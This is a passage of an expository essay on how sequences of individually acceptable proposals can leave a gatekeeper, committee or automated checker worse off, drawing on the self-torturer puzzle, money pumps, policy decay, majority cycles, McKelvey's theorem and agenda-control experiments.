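Requiring a noticeable gain at each step doesn't protect the gatekeeper if the proposer can attach an obvious benefit to each imperceptible loss. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined someone wearing a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. The wearer can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, but setting 0 is painless and the highest settings are agony. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, uses a version in which the wearer gets $100,000 for each move up, can never move back down, and will wear the device more or less forever.

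Each move looks like a good deal, since it brings a lot of money with no noticeable increase in pain. Yet a wearer who accepts them all ends up in unbearable pain and would gladly give back every dollar to return to 0. Quinn thought most people face a similar problem with food, cigarettes or idleness, where a little more never seems to matter.

Philosophers disagree about where the wearer goes wrong. One answer follows from the no-loss proof, which implies that if the wearer's values are consistent and the end is worse than the start, at least one accepted move made things worse. Suppose all the money is worth 100 to the wearer and all the pain is worth −300. Over 1,000 moves, the average move then adds 0.1 in money and subtracts 0.3 in pain. On this view, the wearer's mistake is to assume that a move does no harm because it feels no different.

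Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose reply Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, give a way to detect the hidden increase in pain. The wearer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Since the lowest and highest settings clearly differ, how often the wearer uses each description must change between some neighboring settings. One setting might get "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time, and the next one 4 percent. A sensible wearer would take this as evidence of more pain, and at some point the money would no longer be worth the added pain.

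Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the wearer may care only about how the current feels now, and that what the wearer would say on other occasions doesn't create a felt difference today. They also doubt that when a whole series of moves is bad, its badness must come from individual moves. In their account, a wearer who wants a life without serious pain has a *vague project*, one that no particular moment completes or ruins. Any one move is compatible with the project but too many are not, so the wearer has to stop somewhere, even though no exact stopping point is the right one. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that this is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If so, the puzzle is about vague words and gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

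Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and sticking to it. But it is hard to explain why a wearer who has reached setting 200, and would like another $100,000 for no noticeable pain, should still care about the plan. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds the appeals to plans and to vague projects both incomplete.

A gatekeeper can learn from this dispute without settling it. A wearer who compares only setting 200 with setting 201 has no grounds for stopping at 200 rather than 201. The remedies all use something outside that comparison, whether a record of past reports, a limit fixed beforehand or a sense of how far things have already gone. A fixed limit is by far the easiest of these to build into an automated checker.

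### Small risks that add up

The smallest losses to overlook are often risks. If a step has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a busy gatekeeper may well treat it as safe. But if a hundred such steps carry independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

If each step carries an independent 1 percent risk of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous passes 50 percent at the 69th step. To keep that chance below 5 percent over a hundred steps, each step could carry a risk of only about 1 in 2,000. But if all hundred steps depend on the same possible flaw, so that either all of them are dangerous or none is, the total risk is still 1 percent.

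Tenenbaum and Raffman use smoking to separate risk from gradual damage. Each cigarette might harm the lungs a little until the damage becomes cancer, or each might carry a small, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer. If the damage is gradual, a smoker can look for the point at which another cigarette would do too much harm. If the risks are independent, there is no such point, because the thousandth cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same risk as the first. So it seems that someone who was right to smoke the first would be right to smoke them all.

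If a gatekeeper cares about averages, accumulated risk leaves it worse off on average only when it misjudges individual steps. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 and can happen only once. If each step brings a benefit of 2, a 1 percent risk is worth taking, and so are a hundred such risks, which together gain 200 and lose about 63 on average. If each step brings only 0.5, even the first step isn't worth taking. A gatekeeper that rounds 1 percent down to zero accepts it anyway, and after repeating that mistake a hundred times it has gained 50 and lost about 63 on average.

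So with known risks, the no-loss result still holds, but only on average. A gatekeeper that accepts only steps with a non-negative average value can still be unlucky and end up worse off. If no ordinary benefit would make it accept a 63 percent chance of disaster, it also needs to limit the total risk.

### Going round in a circle

The proof also needs a consistent ranking. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a new professor whose dean can offer three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, since each time the rank is higher and the pay only slightly lower. But the professor also prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more, a large sum in 1955. Starting from A, the professor pays the dean $20 to get C, another $20 to swap C for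 B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Here the dean is the proposer and the professor is the gatekeeper, and the professor considers each swap an improvement. The proof fails at its first line because no numbers can satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$. Committees can have preferences like this even if no member does, as the next section explains.

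It is less obvious that a single person would. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that produces them. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer ignores any difference of 3 points or less and hires the more experienced candidate instead. Take three candidates:

| Candidate | Test score | Years of experience |
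|---|---|---|
| Ann | 110 | 6 |
| Ben | 113 | 4 |
| Cal | 116 | 2 |

The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cal on experience, but prefers Cal to Ann on intelligence because their scores are 6 points apart. The rule treats small differences as noise, as the coffee drinker does, and then breaks the tie on another criterion. An automated checker would have the same flaw if it ignored small differences in a risk score and then chose the more useful option.

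Tversky tested this with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later one paid 25 cents less but had a slightly better chance, and the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw each chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences were easy to miss. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the first and last.

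Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the 8 whose choices leaned toward circular preferences. Over five weeks, each of them made every comparison twenty times. Six of the 8 had circular preferences, 5 of them to a statistically significant degree. One student chose each gamble over its neighbor with the better chance of winning between 75 and 85 percent of the time, yet chose the first gamble over the last only 15 percent of the time. In a second experiment, where students chose among college applicants, Tversky again found more circular choices than consistent preferences would produce. None of the 15 students in the main part of that experiment realized that their preferences were circular, and some flatly denied that this was possible.

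Tversky picked his participants and gambles to produce the effect, so his results don't show how common it is. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) reexamines his data along with more than twenty other studies, and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is still lacking. One difficulty is that someone who ranks the options differently from day to day, but consistently on each day, can produce averages that look circular.

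The no-loss proof holds only if the gatekeeper ranks the options the same way in every round. If a gatekeeper prefers C to A in the morning and A to C in the afternoon, a proposer who notices can charge it a fee to switch from A to C in the morning and another to switch back in the afternoon. So a gatekeeper whose verdicts drift, or depend on the wording of a request, is open to the same exploitation as one with truly circular preferences.

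### Would foresight stop the pump?

The usual objection to money pumps is that nobody who foresaw the whole scheme would fall for it. Gustafsson agrees about the standard version. Suppose the professor knows that the dean will offer C, then B, then A again, with a fee only for the last swap, and works backwards. With B in hand, the professor would pay to return to A, so taking B means ending up with A minus the fee. The professor prefers C to that, so the best course is to accept C and refuse B. The professor then has a contract they prefer to the original.

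But Gustafsson shows that a different set of offers exploits even a professor who reasons perfectly. The dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the discussion:

1. Pay a small fee now and keep A.
2. If you refuse, swap A for B at no charge.
3. If you refuse again, swap A for C at no charge.

The professor could have A for free by refusing every offer, but knows they would accept C if it were offered. Turning down B would therefore mean getting C. The professor prefers B to C and would accept B, so refusing to pay the fee would mean getting B. The professor prefers A to B even after paying the fee, and so pays it. Gustafsson extends the scheme with further offers until the professor pays more than a million dollars.

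The professor could escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. Gustafsson objects more strongly, arguing that when C is offered, the professor prefers it to A, and an earlier decision is no reason to choose the less preferred contract.

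They may be right about what rationality requires of a person. A designer of gatekeepers has a different problem, and can build one that sticks to a plan of refusing every offer in a series. This gatekeeper will sometimes turn down a swap it would have preferred, but it won't pay for what it already has.

### When the fallback sinks

The fourth condition is that nothing changes between proposals. Suppose an office has a phone system worth 10. A supplier offers a new one worth 11, and the manager accepts. When the introductory support runs out, the new system breaks down so often that it is worth only 2. The supplier then offers a support contract that would bring it up to 5. Since 5 is better than 2, the manager accepts that too.

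| Event | Value to the office |
|---|---|
| Old system | 10 |
| Manager accepts the new system | 11 |
| Support runs out | 2 |
| Manager accepts the support contract | 5 |

The manager accepted only improvements, and the office is worse off by 5. The damage happened between the two proposals, when the value fell from 11 to 2 without anyone asking for approval. In general, the most that the proof can promise here is

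$$u(x_T) \ge u(x_0) - D,$$

where $D$ is the total of all the declines between proposals. In the office, $D$ is 9. If the supplier could also offer the old system back, the manager would gladly take it, but the supplier has no reason to.

Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, study a version of this in which nobody causes the decline. They add decline to Romer and Rosenthal's setter model. A policy has a position on a line, about which the proposer and the gatekeeper disagree, and a quality, which both want as high as possible. Quality falls steadily as the world changes around the policy. In one of their examples, existing traffic rules could not prevent thousands of deaths in American cities after the automobile arrived. Everyone agreed that the rules had to change, and the new ones favored drivers over pedestrians.

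In the model, policy starts at the gatekeeper's ideal, where a proposer could ordinarily gain nothing. Once the policy has decayed somewhat, the proposer can combine a repair with a small move toward its own ideal. The gatekeeper accepts because the offer is no worse than leaving the policy to decay. The proposer repeats this as the world continues to change.

Suppose the gatekeeper's ideal is 0 and the proposer's is 5, a policy at position $x$ costs the gatekeeper $x^2$, and a year of unrepaired decay costs 1. If the two sides can revise the policy continuously, its position after $t$ years is

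$$x(t) = \min(\sqrt{t},\ 5).$$

The policy reaches 1 after one year, 2 after four and 3 after nine. After 25 years it reaches the proposer's ideal and stays there. It moves fastest at the beginning because the gatekeeper loses little from small departures from its own ideal. An outsider would see no decay, since every proposal repairs it in time, and might wonder why the gatekeeper keeps making concessions.

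After 25 years the gatekeeper is 25 worse off than at the start, so the outcome fails the whole-outcome test. But the gatekeeper would also have been 25 worse off if it had refused every proposal and let the policy decay. The office manager, by contrast, could have kept a phone system that worked well. When decline is coming anyway, the gatekeeper can't stay at its starting point, and the fairer complaint is that the proposer keeps the whole benefit of the repairs until it has what it wants.

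Looking ahead helps the manager, who would refuse the new phones on seeing where they lead, but it helps Callander and Martin's gatekeeper much less. With losses like those in the example, the policy follows exactly the same path when both sides are far-sighted. A threat to refuse everything until the proposer offers better terms isn't credible, because the proposer knows that if decay went on long enough, the gatekeeper would rather accept the proposer's ideal than keep holding out.

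A gatekeeper does better if refusing brings it a separate benefit. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025), the gatekeeper is an opposition party, and voters blame the government when problems go unsolved. The opposition may win the power to make proposals itself by blocking a repair. When decay is small, the government has to move policy toward the opposition to get a repair approved. When decay is large, the government still has the advantage. An automated checker has nothing to gain from an unsolved problem, so it is closer to the gatekeeper in the earlier model.

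The table shows what can go wrong when each condition fails. One row is about a gatekeeper that doesn't know what a proposal will do, and a later section covers that problem separately.

| Condition | What can happen without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper accepts no losses | Losses too small to refuse add up | Fifty steps that each cost 1 turn 100 into 50 |
| It counts small risks | Steps that each seem safe become dangerous together | A hundred independent risks of 1 percent make 63 percent |
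| It ranks states consistently | It pays to go round in a circle | The professor has the same contract and $60 less |
| The state keeps its value between proposals | It accepts poor repairs to a fallback that has sunk | 10 rises to 11, sinks to 2 and recovers to 5 |
| It knows what each step does | It accepts a loss that looks like a gain | A step that seems worth 1 really costs 5 |
| All conditions hold | It loses nothing, but may miss a larger gain | A step worth 1 rules out one worth 10 |

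## How can the order of votes settle what a committee approves?

A single gatekeeper with consistent preferences can accept one improvement after another and never end up worse off. A committee that decides by majority vote has no such guarantee, even if every member's preferences are consistent.

Suppose a committee of three has to choose between options A, B and C. The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The French mathematician Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. The professor's preferences among the three contracts also formed a cycle, but that came from how one person weighed rank against pay. Here each member's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the committee counts its votes.

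If the committee votes on two of the options and then votes between the winner and the remaining one, the option that comes in last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. If A and B go first, A wins but then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins but then loses to A.

### Worse for everyone in three votes

Ali and colleagues give an example in which a cycle hurts every member. A committee of three starts with option z, and the proposer wants w. The members rank the options like this:

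| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

All three members prefer z to w, so they would unanimously reject w in a direct vote against z. Because they are short-sighted, the proposer instead offers y, then x, then w.

| Proposal | Fallback | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | z | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| x | y | 1 and 2 | 3 |
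| w | x | 1 and 3 | 2 |

Each proposal passes two to one, and the committee ends up with w. This outcome fails the whole-outcome test, since no member would have chosen it over the starting point. Ali and colleagues credit this use of a cycle to McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976).

Scoring each member's options from 4 points for the best to 1 for the worst shows where the loss comes from. Over the three votes, Member 1's score goes from 4 to 1, then 2, then 3. Member 2's goes from 2 to 3, then 4, then 1, and Member 3's goes from 3 to 4, then 1, then 2. Each member gains one point in each of the two votes they win and loses three in the vote they lose. A single gatekeeper would have refused the step that lowered its score by three points, but a committee member can only vote against it.

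The same three proposals can produce different outcomes depending on their order. Of the six possible orders, only one leads to w, two lead to x, and three lead to y. For instance, if the proposer offers x, then y, then w, members 1 and 3 vote x down because they prefer z. Then y passes, and w fails because members 2 and 3 prefer y.

The number of votes matters too. With a single proposal, the most the proposer can get is y, the only option that beats z. It takes two votes to reach x and three to reach w. Once there, all three members would gladly go back to z, but only the proposer could offer it. (Members who could see where the votes were leading might have voted differently, which is the subject of the next section.)

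### Two issues at once

Some committees have no voting cycle for a proposer to exploit. If the options lie along a line and every member's preferences are single-peaked, majority preferences are as consistent as one person's, as Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. With an odd number of members, the median member's preferred option beats every other option. A proposer whose proposals differ only in the size of one budget therefore can't lead such a committee through a series of majority votes back to where it started.

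The protection usually disappears when the committee decides two things at once. Suppose three council members are voting on changes to the road and park budgets. Each decision is a point, with the change for roads first and the change for parks second. Ruth's ideal is (0, 0), Sam's is (10, 0) and Tess's is (0, 10), and each prefers whatever is closer to their ideal. The council starts at (3, 3), close to the middle of the triangle of the three ideals.

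The proposer can use a mirror trick. Draw the straight line through the ideals of any two members, and reflect the current policy across it. Both members are exactly as far from the mirror image as from the current policy, so both will accept a point that falls slightly short of the mirror image. The other member may end up much further away, but has only one vote. Repeating the trick with different pairs gives the following series:

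| Policy | In favor | Distance from Ruth | From Sam | From Tess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | the start | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| (6, 6) | Sam and Tess | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| (6, −5) | Ruth and Sam | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| (14, 3) | Sam and Tess | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 |
| (−13, 3) | Ruth and Tess | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 |

Every proposal brought policy closer to the ideals of two of the three members, but after four votes policy is much further from all three ideals than at the start. The proposer can now choose from many more options, because so many are better for a majority than the current policy. If the proposer's own ideal is (−8, −6), Ruth and Sam will accept it next, although all three members would have refused it at the start.

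By McKelvey's theorem, this works almost everywhere. If members prefer options closer to their own ideal points, and no point on the plane is unbeatable, then a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In Miller's account of the proof, the proposer uses the same method as in the council example. From any point, some majority will accept another point further from the middle, so the proposer can move the committee outward until its current choice is well beyond the target. A majority will then vote to replace that choice with the target.

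*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result from preferences based on distance to any continuous preferences, provided that no two members have the same preferences even within a small region. Preferences are continuous if a tiny change in policy never causes a jump in how much a member likes it. Under these conditions, an agenda can generally reach virtually any point, including, as McKelvey notes, points that every member ranks below some alternative.

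### When no majority wants to leave

The exception is a committee with an unbeatable point, one that no majority would leave for another. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that this requires a special arrangement of the members' ideals. On a plane, with an odd number of members whose ideals all differ, the unbeatable point must be one member's ideal. The other members must form pairs whose ideals lie on exactly opposite sides of that point. With three members, all three ideals must lie on one straight line. With five, the other four form two pairs, each on a line through the central member's ideal.

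When the symmetry holds and members judge by distance, the majority ranks every option as the central member does. The committee then behaves like a single gatekeeper with consistent preferences, and no series of proposals can make the central member worse off. But if one member's ideal shifts slightly and breaks the symmetry, there is generally no longer an unbeatable point, and McKelvey's theorem applies.

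Committees with an even number of members are somewhat more stable. If four members have their ideals at the corners of a square, any move away from the middle takes policy further from at least two of them, so it can't get the three votes it needs. Small changes in the four ideals don't alter this. But in *Euclidean Model with an Even Number of Voters*, Tovey proves that the probability of instability on a plane rises rapidly toward 1 as the number of voters grows.

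Majority rule becomes less stable as a committee decides more issues together. *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield, 1983) shows that, for almost all smooth preferences, an odd-sized committee has no unbeatable option once there are two issues, and an even-sized one has none once there are three. So a proposer who faces a stable committee may be able to unsettle it by adding another issue to the decision.

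The council's policy also made big jumps, from 14 on roads to −13 in a single vote. In *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, Schofield (1978) proved a separate theorem about policies that move continuously instead of jumping, which people often confuse with McKelvey's. With two issues, such a policy is essentially confined to the area between the members' ideals, which for the council is the triangle. Sam and Tess would support a gradual move toward the line between their ideals, but moving past it would take policy away from both of them, so the proposer needs to jump across. With three issues, this protection weakens because cycles come arbitrarily close to every point, as Schofield showed in the later paper.

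### How many votes the proposer needs

Although a series of votes can lead from any point to any other, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) argue in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the series is often impractically long.

Their measure of the difficulty uses *median lines*, which have no more than half of the members' ideals on either side. If an unbeatable point exists, every median line passes through it. If not, political scientists call the smallest circle that touches all the median lines the *yolk*. Its center marks the middle of the committee, and its radius $r$ shows how far the committee is from Plott's symmetry. A single vote can take policy at most $2r$ further from the center. If policy starts at a distance $d_0$, its distance after $n$ votes is therefore at most

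$$d_n \le d_0 + 2rn.$$

Seen from its center, a committee is like the single gatekeeper that lets small losses through, with a tolerance of $2r$.

For the council, $r$ is about 2.9, so each vote can move policy at most 5.9 farther from the center. Moving policy from the center to a point 100 away would take at least 18 votes. If Ruth's ideal were (4.9, 4.9), almost on the line between Sam's and Tess's, $r$ would be only about 0.07 and the same move would take more than 700 votes. A slight asymmetry therefore makes every point reachable in principle, but it doesn't give the proposer much power in a meeting of ordinary length.

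The votes that move policy furthest outward also tend to swing it from one side of the committee to the other, as in the council's series, so they are easy to notice. Limiting how much one proposal can change would make outward movement especially slow. Moving policy toward the center is much easier, since a proposal more than $2r$ closer to the center than the current policy always wins.

Feld and colleagues point out that the theorem rests on other assumptions that favor the proposer. It assumes that the proposer knows every member's preferences and that members will vote for a proposal they only barely prefer. Members who wanted a clear gain before changing anything would block many of the steps. The proposer must also be free to start from the original fallback and leave it behind, which isn't possible under rules that bring it back for a final vote.

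### One checker with several criteria

Even a gatekeeper with one member can have a majority cycle if it judges proposals on several criteria and accepts whichever is better on most of them.

An automated checker might score each version of a program from 1 to 4 on security, speed and readability, and approve a new version if at least two of the scores go up.

| Version | Security | Speed | Readability | Total |
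|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, the original | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| x | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| w | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

These are the three committee members' rankings again, with each member replaced by a criterion. The change from z to y improves speed and readability, the change from y to x improves security and speed, and the change from x to w improves security and readability. The checker scores every change correctly, approves all three, and ends up with a program that is worse than the original on every criterion.

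The checker fails because it counts how many scores go up and ignores how far the others go down. A checker that used the total would have refused all of these changes, because each lowers the total by a point. Adding up the scores gives each version a single value, so the no-loss result applies. But the designer then has to decide how much speed is worth a given loss of security, and counting improvements may be attractive because it seems to avoid that decision.

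In *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, Feld and Grofman (1990) suggest that a single person choosing between complicated options may also act as if several viewpoints in their head were taking a majority vote. For example, someone choosing a home might have one ideal as a parent, another as a commuter and a third as a taxpayer.

In their model, such a person has a "shell", the counterpart of a committee's yolk, and always prefers one option to another if it is more than two shell radii closer to the shell's center. Cycles are therefore possible only among options at similar distances from the center. Feld and Grofman expect the shell to be small for most people, which would make their preferences nearly consistent. A small shell limits how far a single comparison can lead away from the center, but in a long series each step could still lead a little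 further out.

### Agendas in a flying club and a laboratory

The theorems show what a proposer could do with perfect knowledge and obliging voters. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a case from practice. Plott and Levine became interested in what a proposer can actually do when their flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. They had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those left. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

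A few hundred fleets make tens of thousands of possible pairs, too many for a meeting to compare, so the agenda has to put the fleets into groups. A vote on the number of aircraft, for example, would eliminate every fleet of a different size before anyone had compared whole fleets. The person who writes the questions decides which fleets are kept or eliminated together, and the order of the questions determines which fleets remain at each vote.

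Laboratory experiments can show what the same members would have chosen under a different agenda, which a single meeting can't. Researchers can pay participants according to which option wins, so they know what each one prefers. From their experiments, Plott and Levine concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They didn't yet know how wide this range of circumstances was, or exactly why the agenda had so much influence.

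### Less disorder than the theorems allow

Committees seem to be quite orderly when no one controls the agenda. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) asked five-member committees to choose a point on a plane, and paid each member more the closer the result was to that member's ideal point. The committees started from a poor point at the edge, and any member could propose a change or propose to stop. Some committees had a point that no other could beat in a majority vote. For others, Fiorina and Plott shifted one member's ideal point slightly so that no such point existed.

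This small shift had very little effect on what the committees chose, though in theory it should be decisive. Committees with an unbeatable point mostly chose something close to it. The other committees' choices were only slightly more scattered and still fell in the middle of the plane.

One decision per committee is a weak test of stability, because a cycle can only be seen over several votes. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, used the same two sets of ideals but had each committee decide repeatedly. Again, the absence of an unbeatable point had no noticeable effect. Committees with such a point drifted away from it over time, although no majority stood to earn more by leaving. The members may have cared about one another's earnings as well as their own, and given up some money for a more even result.

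These experiments are good evidence that majority rule doesn't wander widely among outcomes by itself. They are much weaker evidence about a proposer who makes all the proposals, because in the experiments the members made them. A member who lost one vote might soon have a chance to propose something that would reverse the loss. In the four-option example, any member with the right to propose could undo the damage by proposing z, which would win unanimously.

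### Members who reward and punish the chair

Order can matter even when there is no cycle and the chair cannot choose the proposals. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) gave three-member committees three proposals, each favoring a different member. A proposal that passed would give that member 6 points and take 2 from each of the others. If all three passed, each member would gain 2 points, but if only the first passed, only the member it favored would gain.

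Members who cared only about their own points would reject every proposal, whatever the order. Nobody has a reason to help pass the last proposal, since there is nothing left to get in return. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to help pass the earlier ones either. But members who return favors may vote for an early proposal, hoping that the member who gains from it will support theirs later.

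The experiment had 225 participants, who each played twelve rounds with changing partners. In some sessions a computer chose the order at random, and in others one member chose it as chair. Some sessions used secret ballots and others showed how everyone had voted. The table gives the share of members who voted for a proposal that would cost them points:

| Order and ballot | First proposal | Second | Third |
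|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, secret ballot | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Chair's order, secret ballot | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Random order, open ballot | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair's order, open ballot | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Early proposals did better under every arrangement, and most chairs took advantage of this. They put their own proposal first 61 percent of the time and last only 8 percent, and they chose first place more often as the rounds went on. An automated checker with no proposals of its own wouldn't be open to this kind of influence, because it couldn't benefit from favors.

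How the other members reacted to what the chair had done depended on how it affected them. With an open ballot, members whose own proposal came second voted for a chair's opening proposal 87 percent of the time and another member's 63 percent of the time. Members whose proposal came last were less likely to support an opening proposal if it was the chair's. With a secret ballot, where the chair couldn't see who had voted no, 19 percent of them supported a chair's opening proposal, compared with 48 percent for another member's.

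Chairs also cooperated more than they had to. In secret ballots, chairs whose own proposal had passed first supported the last proposal 48 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for other members in the same position. This may have reduced the resentment, and the remaining punishment was too weak to stop most chairs from putting their own proposals first.

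## Does it help if the gatekeepers look ahead?

The committee that went from z to w in three votes was short-sighted. Members who see where the votes are leading can vote against a proposal they like to avoid what follows it. For many years, political scientists mostly thought this foresight greatly reduces a proposer's power.

A member looks ahead by starting from the last vote. Nothing follows it, so everyone votes for the option they prefer. Once the members know how the last vote would go from each possible fallback, they can work out what each result of the second-to-last vote would lead to, and so on back to the first vote. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

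Member 1 ranks the options z, w, x, y, member 2 ranks them x, y, z, w, and member 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. Majorities therefore prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x, but also z to x and y to w. The proposer's own order is w, x, y, z.

### A list fixed in advance

Suppose the proposer has to announce the list y, x, w and stick to it. The members know that w would beat x in the last vote but lose to y. After y has passed, members 2 and 3 see that passing x would lead to w, and both prefer y to w. They therefore vote x down, although it is member 2's favorite, and the committee ends up with y.

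The proposer can do better with a shorter list, x and then y. If x passes the first vote, it beats y in the second, and if x fails, y beats z. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y. Members 1 and 2 choose x, so it passes even though a majority prefers z to x.

No fixed list of this kind can get the proposer w, because the starting point, z, *covers* it. One option covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. Everyone prefers z to w, and y, the only option that beats z, also beats w. But z does not cover x, because y beats z and loses to x. Shepsle and Weingast's *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (presented in 1981, published in 1984) showed that a proposer with a fixed list can get only what the starting point does not cover. This means the outcome must be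 reachable from the start in at most two steps, each to an option that a majority prefers to the previous one. From z, it takes one step to reach y, two to reach x and three to reach w.

The *uncovered set* consists of the options that no other option covers, which here are x, y and z. It attracted attention because it seemed to limit the outcomes of majority rule in general. McKelvey's *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* shows that, under fairly general conditions, the set contains the outcomes of two-candidate elections, cooperation in small committees, and far-sighted voting in a legislature. Banks's *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (1985) found that far-sighted voting on a fixed list sometimes rules out even more options.

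However, the reassuring view depended on the type of agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this literature considered only amendment agendas, in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. Congress and many committees often use other types, some of which give the proposer more influence even over far-sighted members.

For example, suppose the first proposal to pass ends the process, and the list is w, x, y. If the committee reaches y, y will pass because it beats z. Refusing x therefore means getting y, which x beats, so x would pass. Refusing w means getting x, which w beats, so w passes in the first vote. Miller showed in 1977 that a fixed list of this kind lets the proposer get any outcome that a chain of majority votes leads to.

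### A proposer who can adapt

Real proposers can often choose each proposal after seeing the last result, instead of fixing a list in advance. Ali and colleagues asked what happens when they do. This could make the proposer more or less powerful, because it can adapt but can no longer threaten to make a later proposal that it won't want to make when the time comes.

Backward induction gives the answer. The table shows where the committee will end up from each fallback, depending on how many rounds are left.

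| Fallback | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With one round left, the proposer offers its favorite among the options that will pass. If the fallback is z, only y will pass. With two rounds left and z as the fallback, the members know that if they keep z now, they will end up with y. If they accept y now, the proposer will replace it with x in the last round. A majority prefers x to y, so y passes now and x passes in the last round. The last column follows from the second in the same way.

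With three rounds, the proposer can make the same three proposals that worked on the short-sighted committee:

| Round | Proposal | Fallback | Outcome if it passes | Outcome if it fails | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | z | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | x | y | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | w | x | w | x | 1 and 3 |

Whatever the proposal is, each vote decides whether the final outcome is w or x. When the members were short-sighted, a different pair supported each proposal. Now that they look ahead, members 1 and 3 vote yes all three times. In the second round, member 3 votes to replace its favorite option with its least favorite. Member 2 votes against x in that round because blocking x then makes it the final outcome.

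Members 1 and 3 both prefer z to w, but they won't both keep refusing every proposal. If z survives until the last round, member 3 will vote for y, its favorite, because the proposer can no longer replace it. If they refuse y in the first round, the proposer will offer it again in the second. Member 1 will then support it along with member 2, because accepting y in that round leads to x, while refusing it makes y the final outcome, which member 1 likes least.

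z would survive if member 3 could make one binding promise, to refuse y in the last round. Nothing could then beat z in that round, and members 1 and 3 would reject every earlier proposal, since each would lead to something they both like less. Member 3 would get z instead of w. But everyone knows that member 3 would do better to break the promise in the last round.

The proposer doesn't need to go step by step. Ali and colleagues point out that it can propose w in the first round and w will pass. The members can then compare w directly with z, and all three prefer z. Nobody has hidden the final outcome from them, but two of them vote for w because refusing it leads to x.

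### The favorite-improvement step

The proposer's method in the example works in general. Let $\phi(x)$ be the option the proposer likes best among $x$ itself and everything a majority prefers to $x$. Ali and colleagues call this the proposer's *favorite improvement*. In the example, $\phi(z)=y$, $\phi(y)=x$, $\phi(x)=w$ and $\phi(w)=w$.

An option $x$ is *unimprovable* if no other option is better for both the proposer and a majority, which means $\phi(x)=x$. The proposer's favorite is always unimprovable. If it is the only unimprovable option, the choice problem is *manipulable*.

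Ali and colleagues' first theorem covers a finite set of $m$ options that everyone ranks without ties. With at least $m-1$ rounds, the proposer gets its favorite in every equilibrium from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. With four options, three rounds are enough.

The proof follows the table above. With one round left, the outcome from $x$ is $\phi(x)$. With two rounds left, refusing the first proposal leads to $\phi(x)$, so a proposal passes if it leads to something that a majority prefers to $\phi(x)$. The proposer's favorite among the outcomes it can get this way is $\phi(\phi(x))$, and it can get there by proposing $\phi(x)$ now. Repeating the argument for $T$ rounds gives

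$$x_T = \phi^T(x_0),$$

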